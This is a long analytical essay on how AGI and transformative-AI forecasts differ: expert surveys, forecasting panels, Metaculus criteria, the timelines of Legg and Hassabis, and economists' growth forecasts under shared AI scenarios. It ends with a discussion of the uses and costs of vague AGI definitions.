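Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the averages reached 50%, which were 2047 and 2116. People often call these years the median forecasts, but they are not medians of the respondents' individual forecasts.

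*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that, for occupations, one large group thought full automation by 2100 almost impossible, while another thought it almost certain. The average of 2116 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed. But the gap between the two milestones exists even without this averaging. Among respondents who named the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, the median answer was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations.

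Some of the survey's other forecasts are already badly out of date. Respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals, but by 2026 it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ* in October 2025, but it does not appear to have published them.

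### Why the answers were 69 years apart

The two dates seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they could probably do any occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or soon afterwards if combining tasks is difficult in itself. The organisers assigned people to the questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

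Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before people gave a date for full automation, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. (The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.)

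The assumption about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. According to Adamczewski, the averaged forecast for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110. For the chance of full automation to be only about 50% by then, respondents would have to expect a three-in-eight chance of a disaster that prevented it (0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5). That is very pessimistic, and it would still put the 10% date for full automation at about 2029, whereas the survey's date was 2037.

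The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Someone who has just tried to imagine a robot surgeon may think of obstacles that the words "every task" do not bring to mind. An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests two other possibilities. Respondents may have assumed that occupations involve physical work but tasks do not, or they may have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instructions. The second mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", although the question explicitly excluded it.

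If people included physical work in one question but not the other, they were dating two different events, and the gap comes from a difference in definitions. If thinking about surgeons made the same event seem further away, the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answer caused by how the question is asked.

Framing clearly affected the survey's forecasts in one case. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI, but its 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. A precise definition is therefore not enough to produce a stable forecast. Researchers could ask the same people about both tasks and occupations to find out how much of the 69 years comes from framing. Anyone who gave very different dates would then have to name an occupation that machines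 could not do even after they could do every task.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting other events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

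1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

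The year 2050 is therefore a conditional forecast. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057, when the expert's overall chance of AGI would be 50% (0.8 × 0.625).

The panel's date is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, although the panel's definition seems much easier to meet. The definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is stricter in other ways, because the system must be on sale, beat unusually good professionals and convince most of the panel. The two surveys also used different respondents and different ways of combining answers, so the dates don't show that experts think office work is harder to automate than all work.

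Letting the panel decide gives the question a clear outcome, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinion rather than about machines. The institute confused the two in an earlier survey. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. An expert who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would also be sure that most of the panel would not. The institute later corrected the wording.

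Experts in the 2026 survey also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. The panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance that most panellists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists (0.8 × 0.25). An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the figures fit Karnofsky's 2016 view that AI could transform the world without being AGI.

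### Fixed wording and changing beliefs

The forecasting website Metaculus uses lists of tests instead of a general definition. It has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI, and for each, a single system must pass every test on the list.

| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it |
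| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Answer 90% of questions across many academic subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

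Neither list mentions jobs, cost or growth. A system that surpassed every lawyer and scientist but could not control a robot would meet the panel's definition of AGI and fail the model-car test. Another might pass all eight tests and still be unable to manage a project for a month.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think narrow criteria like these probably produce earlier dates than the broader definitions in expert surveys. That may explain why Metaculus forecasters give earlier dates than the panel does, but it can't explain why the forecast moved so far under much the same criteria. Metaculus has probably revised the question at least once, because its programming problems come from a collection published in 2021, but adding a test would normally make the forecast date later.

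When surveys repeat a question in the same words, readers can see how researchers' beliefs change even if they reject the question's definition of AGI. Grace's surveys kept the wording of the HLMI question. The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

Forecasts can use the same label for different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "HLMI" in a 2019 survey for machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and reports a median forecast of 2030. That is 17 years earlier than Grace's date of 2047, but the two dates are not directly comparable because the newer definition leaves out physical work and cost, and different people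 answered.

Fixed questions also let people check who was right. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster.

### Legg and Hassabis

In September 2026, DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis helped launch the DeepMind Institute with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. But their best-known forecasts are for different milestones.

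Legg's forecast is for "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The news site Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. His "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

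Hassabis is forecasting AI with the full range of human abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala.

Legg expects full AGI later than Hassabis does, although he expects Minimal AGI sooner. He thinks Minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it. If Minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, one to five years later than Hassabis expects.

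This comparison depends on several assumptions. Legg estimated the gap between minimal and full AGI before most of the progress of 2026, and might now choose a shorter one. If he expected a gap of only a year, he and Hassabis would roughly agree. Since Legg gave a probability of 65%, his central date for Minimal AGI is probably somewhat before the end of 2027. Hassabis gave no probability, so the middle of his range may not be the date by which he sees a 50% chance. The two men may also define "full" AGI differently.

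Hassabis's Einstein Test, in which a system trained only on material from before 1911 must derive general relativity, would not settle that last point. Almost every human would fail it, so it tests for the very top of the human range in one subject. A system could pass and still be worse than a teenager at learning a card game. Failure would also be hard to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than modern systems train on, so the system might lack data rather than ability.

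Legg's adjective "minimal" helps because he has also used "AGI" alone for something similar. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes him defining it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus accused him of moving the goalposts from a stricter definition the two had discussed the year before. Separate names for the two levels let a reader tell which one a date refers to.

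### What kind of difference separates each pair?

Some of these forecasts differ in what they measure as well as in how much of it they require. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be right.

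| Pair of forecasts | Kind of difference | What a comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's Minimal AGI and Hassabis's full human range | Thresholds on one scale | The time between the two levels |
| AI Futures Project's HLMI (cognitive tasks) and Grace's HLMI (all tasks) | Mainly thresholds on one scale, the range of tasks | The time needed for capable robots and lower costs |
| Grace's dates for all tasks and all occupations | Little or none on paper | Answers to both questions from the same people |
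| The expert panel's AGI and Metaculus's general AI | Different quantities that a model could link | Data on how well systems that pass the tests do paid work |
| AGI by 2030 and no major labour impact until 2045 | Different quantities that a model could link | A model of how firms adopt AI |

Each of these pairs has a shared measure. A date for expert-level performance and a date for the first conscious machine might not have one, in which case no procedure could translate one date into the other.

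### Translating one date into another

For the other kinds of difference, someone can translate a forecast of event A into a forecast of event B in five steps:

1. **Describe both events fully.** This includes the tasks, the people used for comparison, the cost, and whether anyone has to use the system. The description should also state whether the date is a 50% date and whether it is conditional on anything.
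2. **Check whether one event implies the other.** A system with the full human range can also do what most people do, so full AGI can't arrive before Minimal AGI. This gives an order without any model.
3. **Estimate the gap.** The best source is the same forecaster, who can say how long B would take once A had happened, and how likely it is that B would never happen.
4. **Combine the probabilities.** Adding two dates together is not enough, because both are uncertain.
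5. **Ask for B directly.** If the forecaster's direct answer differs from the translated one, either the gap is wrong or framing has affected an answer.

For the fourth step, the chance of B by year *t* is a sum over every year *s* in which A might arrive:

P(B by *t*) = Σ P(A arrives in *s*) × P(gap is at most *t* − *s* years)

In the 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave a median chance of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within 30 years. The survey's forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Together, these figures imply about a 50% chance of the speed-up by 2077. HLMI arriving by 2047 contributes about 40% (0.5 × 0.8), and later arrivals add perhaps another 10 percentage points. The 80% figure would apply to 2077 only if HLMI were certain to arrive by 2047.

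This calculation treats the group's averages and medians as the beliefs of one person. It also assumes the gap is the same whenever HLMI arrives, which may be wrong. If HLMI came late, for example, firms might already have spent decades adapting to weaker systems, and the acceleration could follow quickly.

The gap between two milestones is hardest to estimate when the second is an effect on society. Sarma and colleagues cite research which found that productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Forecasters who agree on when a capability will arrive can therefore give very different dates for its effects, depending on which precedent they prefer.

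Researchers can also ask forecasters directly what would follow a milestone. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how society would change if AI reached certain milestones in automating AI research. All participants were given the same hypothetical results, so their disagreements could not come from expecting the milestones at different times. With so few participants, the survey is more useful as a model for larger surveys than as a source of estimates.

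When people still disagree after a translation, they disagree about what will happen, and the evidence so far does not settle who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. They could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much further AI had to go. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace much of this disagreement to beliefs about history, such as whether technological progress tends to accelerate or level off. Two forecasters who differ on that could use the same definition of AGI and still give dates decades apart.

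## Economists and AI experts forecasting from shared scenarios

People who disagree about how much AI will change the economy may expect AI to have different capabilities, or they may expect the same capabilities to have different effects. To separate these possibilities, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI progress and asked economists and AI experts to forecast the US economy under each. If the two professions disagree only because they use words differently, their forecasts should move closer together when everyone considers the same AI.

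The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that the field had no standard way to define AI capabilities and fell back on terms such as "strong AI", "transformative AI" and "AGI". He added that the Forecasting Research Institute was working on a set of well-defined scenarios, which became the basis of the survey.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours to complete on average. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

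| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Surpasses every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home or factory |

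In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if a system was as cheap and reliable as a human. According to the instructions, the scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, which regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay.

Respondents first gave the probability of each scenario. They then forecast growth, employment and other measures, both based on their actual beliefs and assuming that each scenario occurred.

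### The results

Economists and AI experts had almost the same expectations of AI progress. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and AI experts gave 62.0%. For rapid progress alone, economists gave 14% and AI experts 16%.

Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year between 2025 and 2029, barely faster than the 2.4% of the previous five years. The medians for the late 2040s were:

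| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual beliefs | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Slow progress | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Moderate progress | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

These later forecasts better show what respondents expect capable AI to do, because the survey's earlier period ends before the scenarios' deadline. The most advanced systems might not exist for most of that earlier period.

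Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity and personal computers as precedents. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

The economists did expect large changes in work and wealth. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist thought 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

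Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups were small compared with those within them. For 2025–29 under rapid progress, the medians of economists and AI experts were only 0.4 percentage points apart, while the middle half of AI experts ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%. The conclusion is less secure for the late 2040s, when the medians were 1.8 points apart, more than the 1.5 points covered by the middle half of economists. The middle half of AI experts still ranged widely, from 3.1% to 10.0%.

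### Pace or effects?

Suppose Ana expects growth of 4.0% and Ben expects 2.4%. Those two numbers don't show why they disagree. Perhaps both think growth would be 6% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but Ana gives rapid progress a 50% chance and Ben only 10%. Or perhaps both give it a 40% chance, but Ana thinks growth would then be 7% and Ben thinks 3%.

| Source of disagreement | Ana | Ben | Variance from pace | Variance from effects |
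|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4.0% | 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Effects of capable AI | 0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.0% | 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.4% | 0 | 1.6 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the first case, Ana and Ben are each 0.8 points from their average of 3.2%, so the variance is 0.8² = 0.64. In the second, they are each 2 points from their average under rapid progress, which has a 40% chance of happening, so the variance is 0.4 × 2² = 1.6.

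Karger and colleagues did a similar calculation for each group. They also included a third source of variance, the uncertainty that each person expressed about their own forecast. For growth in 2045–49, they found:

| Share of total variance | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Disagreement about effects | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.3% | 0.4% |

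Most of the variance came from respondents' own uncertainty, and nearly all the rest came from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do. But the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave a range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for what they actually expected. So if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts some of their disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects.

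This probably makes little difference. The economists' medians for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.8%. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, that gap would explain only about 3% of the total variance.

A more important qualification follows from the formula for the last row:

variance from pace = variance of the probabilities × (growth under rapid progress − growth otherwise)²

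Economists disagreed a good deal about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 60% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 17%. This disagreement added little to the spread of their growth forecasts because they thought pace mattered little for growth. The published figures imply that they expected rapid progress to add about 1.4 percentage points to growth. If they had expected it to add 14 points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have produced a hundred times as much variance in the forecasts, more than their disagreement about AI's economic effects produced.

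Karger and colleagues also capped growth forecasts at 10% to keep a few extreme ones from dominating the variance. Some AI experts expected much faster growth, so the cap hides part of their disagreement with everyone else.

### Cunningham's comparison of published forecasts

A few months earlier, Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. He compared 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He wrote that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics", a passage that Karger and colleagues quote.

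His evidence was that the studies make very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's estimate, the lowest, assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Donghyun Suh project growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do everything within 20 years. According to Cunningham, Acemoglu and some other academic forecasters effectively assume that AI will not improve at all.

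Both conclusions can be right because they concern different kinds of forecast. A published estimate depends on the level of AI that its author chose to study, which may not be the level the author expects. Acemoglu's figure can't be used to infer how much growth he would predict if robots could work in any factory. The 30% figure comes from an Epoch AI model, but Cunningham reports that the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict growth of 30% over the next ten years.

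Cunningham's comparison explains why the models give such different answers, but it can't show whether their authors would agree about the same AI. The survey tests that directly, but with different people.

### Surpassing people without transforming the economy

Under rapid progress, AI would come close to meeting Karnofsky's jobs condition for transformative AI, which requires AI to do the tasks that make up most jobs at roughly human cost. But on most respondents' forecasts, it would not meet the definitions based on growth or productivity.

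Brynjolfsson and colleagues count AI as transformative only if total factor productivity (TFP) grows by about 3% to 5% a year. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median forecast for TFP growth was 2.5% among both economists and AI experts. The economists' median forecast for output growth, 3.5%, is also far below Cotra's tenfold acceleration and the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. It is lower than the US average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973, although the population was growing faster then.

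The size of the AI experts' growth forecasts also depends on the statistic. Their median forecast for output growth was 5.3%, which a standard model would produce from TFP growth of 3%, the bottom of the economists' range. Yet their median forecast for TFP growth was only 2.5%. Several respondents attributed much of the growth to investment in data centres and power, which TFP excludes.

A minority expected AI to meet the TFP definition. A quarter of economists forecast TFP growth of at least 3.0% in the late 2040s under rapid progress, and a quarter of AI experts forecast at least 5.0%. These respondents could agree with the others about everything AI could do and still disagree about whether to call it transformative.

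### Taking the rapid scenario literally

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a later draft essay, Cunningham finds the survey's growth forecasts hard to believe. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot, and thinks the rapid scenario comes close to this. The scenario also describes only 2030, which leaves another 20 years of progress before 2050.

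His argument uses a standard model in which output depends on capital and labour, and labour earns two thirds of income:

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Suppose the United States has 170 million human workers and 100 million AI systems that can each replace one worker. If the number of AI systems doubles in a year, the total workforce rises from 270 million to 370 million. Output rises by about 23%, even with no new factories or inventions ((370 ÷ 270)^(2/3) ≈ 1.23). Once AI systems far outnumber people, each doubling raises output by almost 60%. Cunningham expects investment to follow, so that output would soon double every year.

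He doesn't think slow adoption would prevent this. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. If potential output doubled annually, it would be 32 times as high after five years, and closing 3.5% of that gap would be enough to double actual output. The weak point is the assumption that the number of AI systems keeps doubling while the rest of the economy lags behind, because those systems need chips, data centres and power stations, which the lagging economy has to build.

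Cunningham also considers whether economists gave moderate forecasts because they thought rapid progress might bring either a boom or a catastrophe. In that case, their pessimistic forecasts should have been worse under rapid progress, but they were slightly better. The median economist gave growth in 2045–49 a one-in-ten chance of falling below 1.0% under rapid progress, compared with 0.4% based on their actual beliefs.

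Another possible explanation is that the scenario says AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, while Cunningham's AGI can do all of them. In the extreme case where the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *s* of the work for nothing, people can move to the remaining tasks and output can rise by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

In such a model, if "most" tasks means 60%, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its starting level, which would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over 20 years. If "most" means 90%, output can rise tenfold, adding about 12 points a year over the same period. If the definition requires every task, this limit disappears.

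But it alone can't explain the forecasts, because economists expected rapid progress to add only 1.5 points more than slow progress. They must also have expected incomplete adoption or smaller savings, which is a reasonable reading of the scenario because it requires AI to be as cheap as people but doesn't require it to be cheaper.

Their other answers suggest that many imagined AI helping workers more than replacing them. Under rapid progress, economists expected people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050. Yet they expected unemployment of 6%, and they expected the share of the labour force in business and analytical jobs to stay at roughly 20%. The scenario describes AI that outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker, so employers would need a reason to keep hiring so many people for office work.

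Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data shown beside each survey question may have led respondents to rely too heavily on the past. Researchers could test this by hiding the data from a random half of respondents.

### How precise are the scenarios?

The scenarios are much more specific than "AGI" but still open to interpretation. The paper describes AI that surpasses people at "most" tasks in one place and at "many" in another. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes AI that outperforms *all* humans at many tasks. Respondents saw longer descriptions but still had to decide how to treat abilities the descriptions did not mention.

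They also had to say which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match for the world in 2030. AI could fall well short of the rapid scenario's description and still be closer to it than to the moderate one. A respondent who pictured that outcome would forecast less growth than one who took every sentence of the description literally, and the variance calculation would count the difference as disagreement about economics.

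Combining research, software and robotics in one scenario creates the same problem. Someone who imagines highly capable software but clumsy robots may expect less growth than someone who imagines both working well. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That makes large differences of interpretation less likely, but a shared misreading would still make everyone's forecasts too low for the scenario as written.

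A follow-up survey could ask the same people about AI that does 60%, 90% and 100% of tasks, holding the cost and number of systems fixed. If their growth forecasts rose sharply at 100%, much of their apparent disagreement with Cunningham would come from different definitions of AI. If their forecasts hardly changed, they would have to explain which part of his economic model they reject.

### Who answered

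Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The 69 economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented regions and experience levels, which changed the results little. But weighting can't correct for opinions that made people more or less willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

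In the Kent Clark Center's poll *AI and Growth*, 46% of a US panel of leading economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that AI would substantially increase growth in income per person over ten years, while 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. This sounds more optimistic than the survey, but the question did not define a substantial increase, so an economist who expects growth to rise from 2.0% to 2.5% could agree.

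The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a better check. It answered a shorter version of the survey in February and March 2026, and included 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists. The economists' median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice that in the main survey. Their median forecast for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress was 4.0%, compared with 6.0% for the AI experts and 5.5% for the computer scientists. So the long-run gap between economists and people who work on AI appeared in a second sample, even when both groups considered the same scenario.

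The most optimistic industry figures may be missing from both surveys. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to consider that the economy could double in a single year during the 2030s. These growth rates are two to twenty times the AI experts' median for the late 2040s under rapid progress. Amodei and Douglas may expect more capable AI than the scenario describes, or larger effects from the same AI. Asking them to forecast growth under the survey's rapid scenario would help show which.

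## Where vague definitions helped and where they failed

The economists and AI experts in the scenario survey could compare forecasts because the organisers gave them all the same description of AI. People who talk about AGI rarely share a description of it, yet they have used the term to raise money, plan research and write laws.

| Case | What the definition measures | Who certifies | What depends on the verdict | What happened |
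|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's transformative AI, 2016 | A change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Nobody | Which causes the organisation funds | It funded AI as a main cause, but most outsiders misunderstood the term |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Performance and breadth compared with skilled adults | Nobody | Nothing directly | The share of tasks a system must pass is still open |
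| Economists' conference, 2025 | Machines as able as the most brilliant people | Nobody, since authors assumed it | Nothing | Sixteen studies, which did not all assume the same technology |
| "We Must Act Now", 2026 | Nothing specific | Nobody | Nothing | Almost 2,000 signatures within days, but no agreed policy |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause, 2019–2026 | Outperforming humans at most valuable work and later, reportedly, potential profit | OpenAI's board, then an expert panel | Licences, exclusivity and payments | The companies dropped it before any panel applied it |
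| EU AI Act, 2024 | Breadth and capability, with training computation as a proxy | European Commission | Duties and fines | In force |
| US defence act, 2025 | Not specified | A committee of officials | The content of a report | Report due in January 2027 |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superiority to humans, or any of six dangerous traits | Courts | Up to 20 years in prison | Not passed, and may cover existing models |
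| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Doing every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Nobody | Whose forecast was right | Dates 69 years apart |
| Scenario survey, 2025–26 | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Nobody, since respondents assumed it | Whether forecasts are comparable | Growth forecasts differed mainly over AI's effects |

Nobody has formally certified AGI or transformative AI in any of these cases, so most of the evidence is about how people prepared for that decision. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because companies already have to work out whether it covers their models.

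### The case for vagueness

In 1984 the American communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity, which teachers of communication usually recommend, was the wrong standard for judging how well an organisation works. People in organisations have several goals, which often conflict, and they can be effective without being clear. He called the deliberate use of vagueness "strategic ambiguity". It lets people with different views unite behind the same words, and it makes change easier. It also strengthens whatever opinion listeners already have of the speaker, which helps people in privileged positions keep them.

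Evans (2009), in *Eric M. Eisenberg, Strategic Ambiguities*, quotes a later essay in which Eisenberg recommended coordinated action "in the explicit absence of agreement". Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, give an example from a British business school, whose goal of "internationalisation" they followed for three years. Because the goal had no clear meaning, groups could use it to press their own interests or to go along with the school's, and they alternated between the two. Their interests never converged, but they acted together, at least for a time.

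This argument is strong when applied to AI. Open Philanthropy could start funding work on AI risk in 2016 without waiting for philosophers to define intelligence or for economists to choose a growth rate. New research fields take many years to build, so waiting would have lost valuable time. Choosing a definition early could also have meant choosing a bad one. Metaculus's test for weakly general AI requires a system to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which few people would now pick as a sign of general intelligence.

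Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a similar case in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted people who worry about AI's present harms to cooperate with people who worry about its long-term dangers, and borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both support a rule that outsiders test a model before its release, without settling which danger is greater. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), it makes sense to set a disagreement aside when the available information can't resolve it and a shared practical problem is urgent. People who thought AI's risks were serious could see both conditions in 2016.

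Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says the vagueness of "AGI" matters more as AI gets closer to it. She compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term gave a useful sense of direction when AI was far from all of them, but it is less useful now that today's systems are inside the cloud.

The forecaster Ruth expects AI to match a typical adult in 2028 and to speed up economic growth in 2047. If she had held these views in 2005, the two events would have been 23 and 42 years away, and "AGI is decades off" would have been a fair summary of both. In 2026 they are two and 21 years away. The 19-year gap matters more now, because this government would have to deal with the first event and the next generation with the second.

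Star's account of boundary objects also requires each group to have a precise version for its own work and to be able to bring back something the others can use. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, the French version of her 2010 essay, she warns that boundary objects are not useful at every scale, or without all the parts of her model. AGI has plenty of precise local versions, such as DeepMind's percentiles and the questions in expert surveys, but the exchange between groups is usually missing. A biologist at the Berkeley museum could use a trapper's specimen, but an economist can't put a DeepMind percentile into a growth model because the percentile includes neither cost nor adoption.

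### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that talk of AGI seriously damages research by worsening six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals.

A vague definition can create an **illusion of consensus**, in which people who share a term wrongly conclude that they share a goal. Suppose all ten members of a research council vote to fund "progress towards AGI". Four want machines that can do paid work, three want machines that learn as efficiently as children, and three want a model of the human mind. The vote is unanimous even though none of these projects has majority support.

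Onlookers made this mistake more often than participants. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a panel because they knew they might disagree, and their chief executives said openly that they did not share a definition. Acemoglu presumably knew that other signatories of "We Must Act Now" expected far more from AI than he did, but a newspaper reader who saw the number of signatures could easily have missed that. Specialists make the mistake too. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI as if it were equivalent to a much stricter one.

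Blili-Hamelin and co-authors object that researchers who treat AGI as an agreed goal stop discussing what the goal should be. They don't object to every contested concept, and they cite an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

They use the term "supercharging bad science" for what happens when a claim is too vague to refute. A team that says only that its model shows signs of AGI can decide after the experiment which results count. This is a danger, but careful work is still possible under a vague label. ARC Prize tests for something it calls AGI, and it reported GPT-6 Astra's scores with both harnesses, so readers could see how much the scores depended on the software around the model.

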